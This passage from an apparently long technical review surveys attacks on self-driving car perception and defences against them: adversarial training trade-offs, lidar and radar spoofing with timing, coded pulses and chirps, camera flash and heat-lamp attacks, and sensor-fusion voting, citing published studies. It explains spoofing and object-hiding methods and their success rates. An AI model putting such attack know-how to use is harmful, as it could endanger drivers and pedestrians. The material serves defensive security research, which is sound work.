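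On clean images, the average precision fell from 56.2 to 53.9. The share of the detector's reports that were wrong rose from 33.4% to 36.6%, and a false report can make a car brake unnecessarily. Mixing clean images into the training data doesn't eliminate the drop. *IPG* (2025) used equal amounts of clean and attacked images, and its clean score still fell somewhat. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a drop for every adversarial training scheme it reviews. It presents a modified network called RobustDet as a better option, but Li, Chen and Hu found that a small change to the attack defeated RobustDet.

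Wu and colleagues were promoting a competing defence, so they had little reason to look for the best adversarial training recipe. They trained their model on one class of object, while PBCAT used many. This probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. A more general explanation, given in *LipSSD* (2026), is that adversarial training for detectors usually depends on a particular attack goal, strength and loss, which may limit how well it transfers to other attacks.

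All of these detector tests used hiding attacks, so they provide little evidence about whether the same training would stop a car from reporting a sign or pedestrian that isn't there.

### Why robustness costs accuracy

In 2018, two theoretical papers with several authors in common argued that these drawbacks might be unavoidable, one addressing the need for more data and the other the loss of accuracy.

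Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a simple problem in which a model has to separate two overlapping clouds of points. They set it up so that one labelled example was enough to classify 99% of normal points correctly. To stay accurate under attack, a model needed more examples, whatever the training method, by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of *d*, the number of values in each input. For a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels, *d* is about 1.2 million and its square root is about 1,100, though this gives only a rough sense of scale because real photographs are not clouds of points. The researchers saw a similar problem with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. Their model learned to resist attacks on nearly all of its training images but on only 47% of new ones.

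The problem in Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, is one that more data cannot solve. Suppose a model can use one strong clue, which is right 95% of the time, and a large number of weak clues, each only slightly better than a guess. Averaging the weak clues gives more than 99% accuracy. But an attacker who can shift every clue a little can make all the weak ones point the wrong way, while the strong one holds. If *p* is the reliability of the strong clue and *e* is the model's normal error rate, then its accuracy under attack is at most

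$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

With *p* at 95%, this is 19 times *e*. A model that is right 99% of the time on normal inputs can be right at most 19% of the time under attack, and one that is right 96% of the time, at most 76%. A model that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. To become robust, a more accurate model has to give up its last few points of accuracy on normal inputs.

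It isn't clear how closely road images resemble this problem. People recognise stop signs accurately and aren't confused by stickers, so a model that does both seems possible. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, perhaps because models use brittle clues that people ignore. The small loss in PBCAT suggests that the trade-off can be mild for an easy task such as finding people in clear photographs. The PBCAT paper treats whether any trade-off is inherent as an open question.

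Later work has made the data problem look less serious. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into two parts. One is whether the model gives the right answer, which requires labels to check. The other is whether its answer stays the same when somebody alters the image, which it can learn from unlabeled images. Carmakers with large fleets have plenty of unlabeled images, but the experiments covered only small images of digits and objects. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) also proves, for two simple models, that more data can widen the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary training before narrowing it.

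Scale has also helped. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in 2017. By 2024, larger models and artificially generated training images had raised this to 73.71%, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). The paper also found that accuracy levels off below 100% as scale increases. People misclassified many of the images that the model still got wrong. The changes allowed in the attack had sometimes destroyed the evidence of what was in the picture, so no amount of training could recover the right answer.

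### When the fake looks right

A convincing phantom, such as a pedestrian projected onto an empty road, creates a similar problem because the image doesn't contain the evidence for the correct answer, "empty road". A model that reports a pedestrian has described the image correctly. When a stop sign has stickers on it, by contrast, the image still contains the information the model needs, and the model has to learn to use it.

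Suppose a projection produces exactly the same image as a real person. The model receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer and be wrong in one of them. If 999 of every 1,000 such images show a real person, the model will learn to report a pedestrian with about 99.9% confidence. Engineers could add projections to the training data until half of these images were fakes, but that would only lower the model's confidence to 50% for real pedestrians and projections alike.

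Adversarial training may even make a model more likely to mistake a projected pedestrian for a real one. Tsipras and colleagues found that robust models rely more on features that people also find meaningful. This helps against stickers because the model relies more on the sign's shape, but a projected pedestrian also has the right shape. A model that has learned to ignore odd textures and colours might miss the details that distinguish a projection from a real person. None of the detector tests above included a phantom, so this remains a guess.

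Real phantoms have visible flaws. The road surface shows through, and a flat picture may be the wrong size for where it appears to stand. A model could learn to reject some fakes, such as the black-and-white speed limit signs that fooled the Mobileye unit, by examining a single image. Such training could stop the cheapest phantoms and force attackers to buy a better projector or wait for a darker night. It would help least with small or distant objects, because the camera records too few pixels to distinguish a phantom from a real object.

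Beyond that point, the system needs other information. One source is lidar, though Tesla and others dispute whether a car needs it. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists depth and geometry as lidar's strengths. Several camera frames from a moving car can also reveal depth that a single frame does not.

Even perfect depth measurement would not expose every fake. Somebody could steal a real stop sign and put it up beside a motorway. It would have the right shape, colour, size and distance, and any sensor would detect it. The system would need information about the road to determine that the car should not stop for it.

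## Sensors built to reject injected signals

An attacker's transmitter can inject a laser pulse or radio wave that imitates an echo. Lidar and radar send out their own signals, so engineers can design them to reject returns that don't match those signals. This defence needs no training data. A camera sends out no signal, so it has less to compare the incoming light with.

### How a laser pulse becomes a false object

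A lidar calculates the distance *d* to an object from the echo's travel time *t* and the speed of light *c*:

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

The division by two accounts for the trip out and back. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an echo that arrives one nanosecond late makes the object seem 15 centimetres farther away. To create a false point 20 metres away, an attacker has to get a pulse to the lidar 133 nanoseconds after the lidar fires.

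An attacker 50 metres away who wants to fake an object 20 metres from the lidar must fire about 33 nanoseconds before the lidar does, because the attacker's light takes 167 nanoseconds to arrive and a real echo from 20 metres takes only 133. The attacker therefore has to predict when the lidar will fire. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes a method in which a photodiode picks up the lidar's pulses and a delay circuit triggers the attack laser during later firing cycles. An attacker who returns each pulse on arrival can only create points farther away than the attacking device.

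Older lidars fire on a predictable schedule. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) aimed an improved spoofing device at the Velodyne VLP-16, the lidar that most earlier studies had attacked. They placed more than 6,000 false points across more than 80 degrees and could arrange them in the shape of a car or a person. Each point was off by about 10 centimetres (0.7 nanoseconds of timing error) within a frame, and the whole shape shifted by about 35 centimetres (2.3 nanoseconds) between frames.

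Earlier attacks that made fake objects appear used about 200 points, while a real car just ahead produces about 2,000. Several software defences relied on attackers being unable to reproduce a whole car, but attackers can now do this with this lidar.

### Random timing and coded pulses

Researchers proposed sensor-level defences early on. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) credits Shin and colleagues with suggesting random pulse directions, random pulse shapes and a narrower receiving angle, though they acknowledged shortcomings in each. Newer lidars include some randomness, but mainly to stop nearby lidars from interfering with one another.

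The Livox Horizon lidar varies the time between shots from about 4.0 to 4.3 microseconds. An attacker who always guesses the middle of that range will be wrong by up to 150 nanoseconds, which moves a false point by up to 22.5 metres. Each point gets a different error, so the points of a false car scatter. The RoboSense Helios varies its timing much less, with a standard deviation of about 5 nanoseconds. That moves a typical false point by 75 centimetres, which is enough to blur a false car but not to scatter it.

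The Hesai XT32 appears to use pulse coding, sending two pulses for each measurement, varying the gap between them, and accepting only echoes with the matching gap. An attacker who doesn't know the gap can match it only by luck.

Longer codes would be harder to match, but unlike random timing, they would shorten the lidar's range. Eye-safety limits cap the laser's power, so each of *N* pulses gets only 1/*N* of it. Sato and colleagues estimate that range falls roughly in proportion to 1/√*N*, which would leave about 71% of the original range with two pulses and half with four. Lasers at 1,550 nanometres are safer for the eye and might allow longer codes.

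The team studied nine lidars and reported both attack measurements for seven. The last column of the table below shows how many real points disappeared within the attacked angle during a hiding attack that needs no synchronisation.

| Lidar | Protection | False points placed | Real points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 78% |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Two lasers fire at once | 9,711 | 72% |
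| RoboSense Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | 25% |
| Intel L515 | Random timing | 321 | 91% |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | 80% |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | 44% |
| Hesai XT32 | Coded pulses | 113 | 2% |

The large number for the Horizon is misleading because its false points were noise at random distances. The attacker could freely choose the shape of the false points only on the VLP-16. On the VLP-32c, every false point was accompanied by another at the same distance. The Ouster's low numbers are weak evidence about the effect of random timing, since the team had no laser diode that matched the sensor's unusual wavelength. The Helios has a very tall field of view, which lowers its removal figure. In the central band, where cars and people appear, the attack removed about as many points as on other lidars.

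Sato and colleagues then simulated the false points in recorded road scenes. Without random timing, five object detectors reported the false car in 80 to 100% of cases. With random timing, the average across its different levels fell to between 16 and 34%, depending on the detector. Pulse coding as weak as the XT32's reduced the success of appearing attacks by only 3% on average, because about a hundred points in the right places were usually enough for an attack to succeed.

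A detector's ordinary training data also made a large difference. With random timing, one detector design reported the false car in 10% of cases when trained on the data used for Baidu's Apollo driving software, and in every case when trained on nuScenes, a public collection of driving data. The nuScenes version could recognise a car from only ten points, so it was easy to fool with false points but hard to blind, while the reverse was true of the Apollo version.

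These simulations may overstate the benefit of random timing, because Sato and colleagues list and simulate distance errors twice as large as their own formula gives for the firing intervals they measured. The researchers recommend as much randomness as possible, but more randomness did not always help. One detector detected 2% of false cars at the Helios's setting and 60% at the widest setting tested.

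### Hiding real objects

To hide a car, an attacker only needs to move its real lidar points, and it doesn't matter where they end up. In high-frequency removal, the hiding attack used for the table above, the attacker fires pulses faster than the lidar does. At one million pulses per second, an attack pulse arrives within a microsecond of every shot, so the lidar records a point at a random distance of up to 150 metres. Randomizing when the lidar fires can't prevent this, because the attack works whenever it fires. In an outdoor test, the attack hid five real cars from Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds.

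The researchers also ran the attack in a driving simulator, with a car approaching a stationary sedan at 40 kilometres per hour. When the attack began 18 metres or more from the sedan, the car hit it in all ten runs, whether it had the unprotected VLP-16 or the Helios with random timing. The car never hit the sedan when it had the XT32, which uses coded pulses.

An attack designed to beat pulse coding soon changed that picture. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, a study presented in 2025, reasoned that a lidar has to tolerate small errors in the gap between coded pulses. If the tolerance is *T*<sub>α</sub> and the attack pulses are *T*<sub>A</sub> apart, the chance of matching the code is ideally

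$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{T_\alpha}{T_A}\right)$$

The XT32's estimated tolerance is about 42 nanoseconds. At one million pulses per second, the pulses are 1,000 nanoseconds apart and the chance of a match is 4%, not far from the 2% in the table. At 24 million per second, the pulses are 42 nanoseconds apart, so one should match every time.

A laser firing that fast overheats and loses power, so the researchers fired only while the lidar was scanning the object they wanted to hide. Limiting the attack to a window of 20 by 20 degrees leaves the laser idle about 97% of the time. Within the attacked angle, they removed 96% of the XT32's points and all the points from another coded lidar, the Hesai AT128. The earlier attack had removed at most about 20% from either. The new attack also stopped a detector using the XT32 from finding a real car 12 metres away, with 98% success over 15 seconds.

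Pulse coding still makes spoofing harder for an adaptive attacker, who has to know roughly where the lidar is pointing and keep receiving its light.

### Attacks on moving cars

*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a paper about malicious software inside lidars, argues that spoofing is hard to sustain against moving vehicles because it requires precise aiming, timing and continuous contact. At 100 metres, an attacker whose aim is off by one degree misses by 1.7 metres. But Sato, Suzuki and colleagues had already largely solved the aiming problem on a straight, flat road. They used an infrared camera to find the lidar by its laser light and a motor to turn two wide attack beams toward it. The spoofing device cost about $2,300, plus about $11,400 for laboratory electronics and a laptop.

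The team placed the device beside a private road, with a pedestrian standing ten metres from it and two metres outside the lane. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof toward the pedestrian and the device from 110 metres away, at speeds of 10 to 60 km/h. They recorded four runs at each speed. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian. The attack figures come from the 60 km/h runs.

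| | 20–30 m | 30–40 m | 40–50 m | 50–60 m | 60–70 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livox Horizon (random timing), no attack | 0% | 0% | 11% | 6% | 24% |
| Livox Horizon, under attack | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hesai AT128 (coded pulses), no attack | 51% | 47% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Hesai AT128, under attack | 50% | 87% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the Horizon result, the attack hid a pedestrian until the car was about 20 metres away, although the detector found the pedestrian reliably without the attack. Twenty metres is about the braking distance at this speed, excluding reaction time.

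The AT128 result is harder to interpret. Beyond 50 metres, the detector always found the pedestrian without the attack and never did with it. Between 20 and 30 metres, where braking becomes urgent, it missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, so the test shows no effect at that range. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop in the attack's success mainly to their receiver, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's light. They expect a better receiver or better prediction to fix this, but they tested neither.

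Their appearing attack at 60 kilometres per hour used the older VLP-32c. It placed about 1,000 points in the shape of a wall 20 to 30 metres ahead of the car. They also attacked a small self-driving vehicle that used this lidar and ran Autoware, an open-source driving program. The vehicle hit an inflatable car at 5 kilometres per hour in one test and stopped for a false wall at 15 kilometres per hour in another. None of these tests shows an attack causing a vehicle with a newer lidar to crash, and none involved a driver-assistance system on sale.

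The attacked part of the scan looks like random noise, so the researchers suggest that software could detect the pattern and slow the car. This would reveal that something is wrong, but not that a pedestrian is there. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) tries to recover the hidden scene from the full waveform of the returning light. It argues that the points alone no longer contain enough information to do this, and that earlier protections don't prevent missed pedestrians.

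Attackers may also be able to interfere with a lidar without using light. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) describes electromagnetic interference that disturbs the lidar's receiving circuit, monitoring sensors and beam steering. A check on the timing of laser pulses might not catch an error that begins in the electronics.

### Frequency sweeps in lidar and radar

Frequency-modulated lidar sends out a continuous beam instead of separate pulses, and the beam's frequency rises steadily during each sweep. The receiver mixes the returning light with the outgoing beam. Because the echo left the lidar earlier, when the frequency was lower, the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance. Other light doesn't produce a steady difference, so simple pulses should have little effect unless they are strong enough to overload the receiver. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues did not test this type of lidar,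 though they noted that it might respond differently to spoofing.

Car radar commonly works the same way with radio waves, and engineers call each sweep a chirp. An echo from 50 metres away returns after a third of a microsecond. If the chirp's frequency rises by 15 megahertz every microsecond, the echo is 5 megahertz below the outgoing wave when it returns. An attacker who transmits a copy of the chirp at the right moment creates a false object at that distance, and a timing error of 0.1 microseconds moves it by 15 metres.

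As in lidar, the radar can start each chirp at a random time. It can also vary how fast the frequency rises. If the radar's frequency rises by 16 megahertz per microsecond and the attacker's by 15, the difference between the two frequencies grows throughout the chirp. The false object's energy then spreads over many distances instead of forming one clear peak.

An attacker can get around this by recording and returning each chirp, which copies its slope automatically. If the slope is 15 megahertz per microsecond, raising the frequency of the returned signal by 3 megahertz makes the false object appear 30 metres closer. If the next chirp is twice as steep, the same shift moves the object by only 15 metres. The radar can therefore check whether an object's apparent distance jumps when the slope changes, which a real car's would not. An attacker with equipment fast enough to measure each slope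 could still adjust the shift in time.

This reasoning comes from how radar measures distance, not from attacks on a car, and it applies only to false objects. Strong radio noise can drown out a weak echo no matter how the radar varies its chirps, so attackers can still hide real objects, as they can with lidar.

### Flashes, lasers and heat lamps

A camera can reject light only by its colour, brightness or timing. An infrared filter can block an infrared laser without removing any light a visible-light camera needs. It can't block a projected image of a pedestrian in ordinary colours, because the camera needs the same colours to see real pedestrians.

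A short exposure prevents bright light from washing out the image, but leaves dark areas too dark. Many cameras therefore take several exposures of different lengths and merge them, a technique called high dynamic range (HDR) imaging. This assumes that the light stays the same from one exposure to the next. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) exploit that assumption in *Lights, Camera, Attack* by aiming a pulsed light at the camera. The pulses fall unevenly across the exposures, so merging the exposures can produce a darker image even though the attacker has added light.

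The attacker needs a clear line of sight but doesn't need to synchronise the pulses exactly with the camera. In simulation, the attack worked best in dim surroundings, at short range and with the light aimed almost directly at the lens. The researchers tried it on eight camera platforms, including the Comma 3X, a device that runs openpilot. With the car stationary outdoors, the area around a traffic cone became very dark in 23% of frames. Openpilot's display also stopped showing the planned path and the warning that something was blocking it. The researchers don't claim to know which part of the software caused this, and they didn't test a moving car.

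Their defence compares the exposures before merging and discards any that are inconsistent with the others. It caught the corrupted exposure in all 756 test cases, with no false alarms on clean images, and reduced the typical brightness error from 60% to 13%. The researchers tested it on night scenes with three exposures, using their own software because they can't change the proprietary processing inside a commercial camera. On real roads, flashing emergency lights or flickering LED signs might also cause the camera to discard exposures, and losing the longest one would remove detail from dark areas. Some newer sensors capture bright and dark detail at the same time instead of in sequence. This should remove the weakness the attack relies on, but the study did not cover these sensors.

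Thermal cameras record heat, which a projected pedestrian mostly lacks. They have weaknesses of their own, though. Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The Heat is On*, attacked three of them with heat lamps that drivers can't see:

- The camera has to compress thousands of heat levels into 256 shades. In a scene with many different temperatures, a hot lamp can leave a pedestrian with too little contrast to detect.
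- The camera recalibrates itself every few minutes. If a person-shaped heat source is in view at that time, perhaps while the car waits at a red light, a false person can appear in the image minutes after the source is gone.
- Heat can also produce ghost shapes through the camera's lens and shutter assembly, which the detector may report as obstacles.

In driving tests at up to 40 kilometres per hour, the attacks hid pedestrians in up to 100% of cases and created false obstacles in up to 91%. The researchers added signal processing that looks for each of these effects and corrects the image before the detector receives it. With this processing, the contrast attack reduced detection accuracy by 4% instead of 50%. The processing also removed all the false shapes in outdoor tests. The detector needs no retraining, but each correction addresses a known weakness, so a new kind of attack might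 require another correction.

Visible lasers can draw streaks or coloured circles across an image. In *Blinded by the Beam*, Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026) found that even a fixed laser pattern made objects harder to recognise. Their detector combines image statistics with geometric features and identified attacks with more than 90% accuracy on a small computer. A university summary mentions machine learning but not whether the detector was trained on attack images, so the result isn't yet evidence that a defence can work without them. An accuracy just above 90% would also be low for a camera that takes dozens of frames per second, unless the system combined decisions across frames.

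### Real light from a fake object

All of these protections check the signal for faults. A steady projection of a pedestrian looks the same in every exposure, so a camera that discards inconsistent exposures will keep them all. A cardboard car reflects each lidar pulse at the right time and with the right code, because the echo is genuine. Light from a sign with stickers on it is also genuine. To reject such fakes, the system has to judge the object itself.

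## Adding radar or lidar to check the camera

A projected pedestrian looks much like a real one to a camera, but there is no solid body to reflect a laser pulse or radio wave, so the signal travels on to whatever lies behind. Lidar or radar could therefore expose the fake without being trained on projections. Whether this helps depends on what the system does when the sensors disagree.

### What an echo can reveal

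Suppose a camera 1.5 metres above the road sees a child one metre tall, 20 metres ahead. The camera's line of sight past the top of the child's head reaches the road 60 metres ahead, so an image projected onto the road has to stretch from 20 to 60 metres to look the same to the camera. A lidar would measure every point on the real child at about 20 metres, but would measure the projection as flat road between 20 and 60 metres away.

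Radar gives weaker evidence. A person reflects radio waves much less than a car does, and many driver-assistance radars discount stationary echoes because bridges and manhole covers produce them constantly. A real pedestrian standing still may therefore also lack a clear radar reading.

*PHANTOM* (2025), a study of distorted images that look like solid objects from an approaching car, names lidar and radar as ways to check an object's three-dimensional shape. It warns that they add hardware cost, calibration work and computing. It also asserts that adversarial training can't cover every geometry these images can take, which is the main reason a physical check is attractive.

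Radar and lidar echoes contain no lettering, though, and *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) points out that lidar has trouble capturing colour, so only the camera can read a speed limit or tell a red light from a green one. The table below applies this to fakes like those described earlier.

| Fake | What radar or lidar would find | Does this expose the fake? |
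|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian projected onto the road | Bare road | Yes |
| Wall painted to look like open road | A wall | Yes |
| Patch that makes the camera miss a car | A car | Yes |
| Stop sign in a billboard advertisement | A large flat panel | Only if the system looks for a separate sign-shaped plate |
| Stickers that make the camera miss a stop sign | A plate on a pole | Partly, since the plate could be any sign |
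| Speed limit sign altered with tape | A real sign | No |
| Stickers that continue a lane line | Flat road | No |

Many lidars also record how strongly each point reflects, which can help them pick out fresh lane paint, but an attacker can imitate the paint with reflective tape. The stickers that led a Tesla into the oncoming lane would probably pass any check by radar or lidar.

### Two sensors, two ways to vote

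Suppose an attack fools the camera with probability *a* and, independently, the second sensor with probability *b*. The system could report an object only when both sensors detect it, or whenever either one does.

If both must agree, an appearing attack has to fool both sensors, and the chance of that is

$$ab$$

A hiding attack only has to fool one of them. The system keeps the real object only if the attack fails against both, so it loses the object with probability

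$$1-(1-a)(1-b) = a+b-ab$$

If either sensor is enough, the two formulas swap. The table shows the results when each attack has a 20% chance of fooling each sensor.

| Rule | Accepts a fake | Loses a real object |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 20% | 20% |
| Both of two must agree | 4% | 36% |
| Either of two is enough | 36% | 4% |
| Two of three must agree | 10.4% | 10.4% |

A car with two sensors can require both to detect an object or accept a detection from either, but neither rule does better than one sensor against both fake objects and hidden ones. A carmaker that worries most about sudden braking would require agreement, while one that worries most about missed pedestrians would accept either sensor. Requiring two of three sensors to agree does better than one sensor against both kinds of attack, but all three must be able to detect the object.

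For a phantom, *b* is close to zero because a projection gives the radar nothing to detect. The outcome then depends almost entirely on the rule for combining the sensors. If both sensors must agree, the phantom fails, but if either is enough, it works as well as it would on a car without radar. Nassi and colleagues guess that the Tesla braked for their projected pedestrian as a precaution, which would fit the second rule.

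The 4% in the table also depends on the two sensors failing independently. Let *q* be the chance that an attack which fools the camera also fools the second sensor. The chance of fooling both is then

$$aq$$

With independent failures, *q* is 20%. If *q* rises to 90% while *a* and *b* stay at 20%, the system that requires agreement accepts 18% of fakes, hardly fewer than the camera alone. It also loses 22% of real objects, slightly more than the camera alone.

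Fog can raise *q* because it affects both cameras and lidars. An adaptive attacker raises *q* deliberately by choosing an attack that works on both sensors.

### Fusion is not always a vote

The voting rules describe late fusion, in which separate software for each sensor lists the objects it detects and a final step matches the lists. The lidar's box, drawn onto the camera image, must typically overlap the camera's box by some minimum amount to count as a match. Engineers can write the matching step as ordinary rules, which Cao and colleagues note are easier to debug than a neural network and can include safety requirements.

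Early fusion combines the data before the software detects objects from any one sensor. The software might match each lidar point to a camera pixel, add that pixel's data to the point, and pass the results to a single network. In middle fusion, a separate network for each sensor first turns its data into features, which are numbers that describe things like edges and shapes. Another network then merges the features and detects objects. Most recent models that combine camera and radar work this way.

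Nothing in these learned designs forces the sensors to agree. Imagine a very simple model that adds 0.8 times the camera's evidence to 0.3 times the lidar's, and reports an object if the total exceeds 0.5:

- A phantom gives the camera evidence of 0.9 and the lidar none. The total is 0.72, so the model reports it.
- A patch on a real car cuts the camera's evidence to 0.1, while the lidar's is 0.9. The total is 0.35, so the model misses the car.

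The system's output follows the camera in both cases, although it has two sensors. Ordinary training may not correct this, because the sensors nearly always agree in ordinary driving, so the training data contains few conflicts for the model to learn from.

Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, found the second problem in real models. They tested six detectors that combine camera and lidar by early or middle fusion. In recorded street scenes, they added a computed patch to one object in the camera images and left the lidar data untouched. The detectors' average confidence in that object fell from 0.728 to 0.156. A camera-only detector's confidence fell from 0.955 to 0.095, so the lidar helped a little. A separate lidar detector that could report objects on its own would still have had all of the object's lidar points.

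The design of the model mattered more when the patch was on the road instead of on an object. Two of the six detectors then missed many nearby cars and pedestrians. The average precision of the worse one fell from 0.824 to 0.353, where 1 is perfect. The other four detectors barely changed.

The team also photographed three pedestrians with and without a printed patch and inserted them into recorded scenes with matching lidar data. With the patch, average confidence fell from 0.672 to 0.217. This is evidence that the patch still works when printed, but the test didn't use a moving car. The attacker also needs to know the model well enough to compute the patch from its gradients.

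### When one sensor's data gets worse

An ordinary car is more likely to pair its camera with radar than with lidar, but until recently there was little evidence on how well camera and radar together resist attack. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) systematically tested five existing models on nuScenes recordings. Two of the models detect objects, and three estimate distances across the image.

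Eight of the researchers' perturbations altered the camera image. Three were general blurs, like those from a dirty lens, and four were motion blurs, which an attacker can cause by disturbing a camera's stabiliser with sound. The eighth imitated an extra lens held in front of the camera. Three more perturbations altered the radar data by changing measured distances, adding ghost points or removing real ones. They altered only one sensor's data at a time.

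The table compares the strongest Gaussian blur, which smears the whole image, with radar distances that are off by 200%. The clean scores differ slightly between the camera and radar tests for most models, so each result has its own baseline. The study lists two sets of camera results for RC-PDA, and the table uses the more accurate one.

| Model | Measure | Camera blurred | Radar distances wrong |
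|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Average precision (higher is better) | 0.363 → 0.272 | 0.380 → 0.365 |
| CRN | Average precision (higher is better) | 0.473 → 0.353 | 0.575 → 0.530 |
| RC-PDA | Average distance error in metres | 0.83 → 1.91 | 0.88 → 1.07 |
| Cam&mmWave | Average distance error in metres | 2.04 → 10.53 | 2.04 → 2.31 |
| DORN | Average distance error in metres | 2.38 → 4.68 | 2.26 → 2.64 |

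The blur lowered the two object detectors' scores by about a quarter, while the false radar distances lowered them by 4% and 8%. Other radar perturbations also had small effects. With 70% of the radar points missing, CRN's score fell only from 0.575 to 0.559. With 10% more points added as ghosts, both detectors scored very slightly higher than on clean data, so differences of that size are not meaningful.

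Moderate camera attacks did almost as much harm as strong ones. CRN's score had already dropped to 0.362 at the middle blur setting. Cam&mmWave was the most fragile model. Even the weakest vertical motion blur raised its distance error from 2.04 to 7.16 metres.

This is better explained by how little the models rely on radar than by radar being the more trustworthy sensor. Zhou and colleagues explain that detectors of this kind commonly propose objects from the camera image first and then keep only the radar measurements that match a proposal. The detectors also give less weight to radar measurements that look unreliable, and some fall back on the camera when radar support is missing.

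That filtering protects the models from ghost radar points. But it would also let a projected pedestrian through, because the camera proposes the pedestrian and the models don't reject a proposal that lacks a radar echo. The study didn't test this, since its perturbations degrade the whole output without aiming for a particular error, and none puts a false object in front of the camera. A heavy blur and a 200% distance error also can't be compared on a common scale, so the measured gap between the sensors depends partly on the settings the researchers chose.

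### Attacks designed for several sensors

A second sensor also gives attackers another target. Wool and a colleague at Tel Aviv University (2021) describe a single rogue radar that can fake both an object's distance and its speed. Attackers can fool lidar by injecting false points or using mirrors. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), six mirrors created a false obstacle in the lidar data of a self-driving test vehicle, and the vehicle stopped for it. If the system accepts any object that a single sensor reports, adding a sensor also exposes the system to that sensor's false detections.

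Checking lidar against the camera stops the crudest lidar spoofing attacks. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) tried to create false cars by adding isolated clusters of lidar points to recorded scenes. Three of the four camera-lidar models they tested this way generally accepted less than 5% of the false cars. The fourth did worse, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

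The researchers then moved the false points into line with a real car. A single camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so lidar points in the same direction as the car seem to confirm it even if they are at the wrong distance. The researchers call this a frustum attack, after the pyramid-shaped region of space that one box in the camera's image covers.

In one example, a car 25 metres away had 238 genuine lidar points. Adding 20 false points about seven metres behind it made the model place the car there instead. This error makes the gap look longer than it is, which can delay braking.

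Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million such attacks on seven detectors, four of which combine camera and lidar. For nearly every car between 15 and 40 metres away, at least one combination of point count and distance created a false car. On all but one detector, they could also make about half of the real cars at 35 metres disappear. These figures show how often a successful attack exists, not how often an attacker would find it. The team also used a laser device to place false points behind a real parked car and move them back and forth, but had not fully demonstrated the attack with both the device and the target moving.

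In a frustum attack, the attacker needs only a rough idea of where the real car is and no knowledge of the detection model. The attack works because one camera can't measure distance well, so a second camera set apart from the first, or any other reliable distance estimate from the images, might expose it.

#### One object that fools both

Cao and colleagues challenged the assumption that cameras and lidar fail independently. A sticker changes how an object looks to a camera and a laser changes what a lidar records, but an object's shape affects both. They used a computer to design dents in the surfaces of a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car, adjusting them until both the camera and lidar detectors missed the objects. Points on the surface moved by an average of about 3.4 centimetres or less, so the cone looked slightly worn.

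The researchers counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the object, because no rule for combining their outputs could then recover it. In tests on 100 recorded scenes for each object, using detectors from Baidu's Apollo and others, 91 to 100% of the attacks succeeded. Random dents of a similar size worked only 8% of the time, so the attacks' success depended on the computed shape. The researchers designed each shape with full knowledge of the detectors, but about 75% still worked on other combinations of detectors.

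In a simulator, a car running Apollo at 30 kilometres per hour hit the dented cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. The physical evidence is more limited. On a model road at about one-seventh scale, the camera and lidar detectors both missed a 3D-printed cone at 18 of 20 positions. A full-size printed cube fooled the lidar detector in 107 of 108 frames recorded from a real vehicle, but that test didn't include a camera.

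Training on attack data did not easily solve the problem either. Adding dented objects to the camera detector's training data reduced the attack's success from 100% to 69%, with no loss in detecting normal objects. A shortened form of adversarial training reduced it only to 95%. Smoothing the camera and lidar inputs did slightly better, at 66%, but Cao and colleagues warn that adaptive attackers are known to get past such filters. The comparison puts training at a slight disadvantage, because the team could not retrain Apollo's detectors and used only two attack steps per update in its adversarial training.

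None of these tests included radar. The researchers expect that radar might make the attack harder but not impossible, since dents could also change the radar echo.

#### Two matching signals

An attacker who can't fool both sensors with one object could spoof each one separately. In their 2026 review, Khan and colleagues found that only seven of 48 studies attacked systems combining several sensors, and only a few of those coordinated attacks on more than one sensor. They add that researchers who defeat a single sensor often recommend fusion without testing whether it would stop the attack.

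In a representative scene from a simulated attack on camera and lidar, the detector reported a false pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car farther away. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) extended the attack to 400 scenes, half with a false car and half with a false pedestrian, placed 20 to 40 metres ahead. The detector accepted the false object in 342 scenes (85.5%).

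That success rate may be weaker evidence about fusion than it seems. The detector was PointPillars, which Hallyburton and colleagues list as a lidar-only model. Khan and Hasan describe it as part of a pipeline that also uses the camera, but they report a success rate only for the combined attack. If the false lidar points alone would have produced the same detections, the camera half of the attack did nothing. Testing each half separately would settle this.

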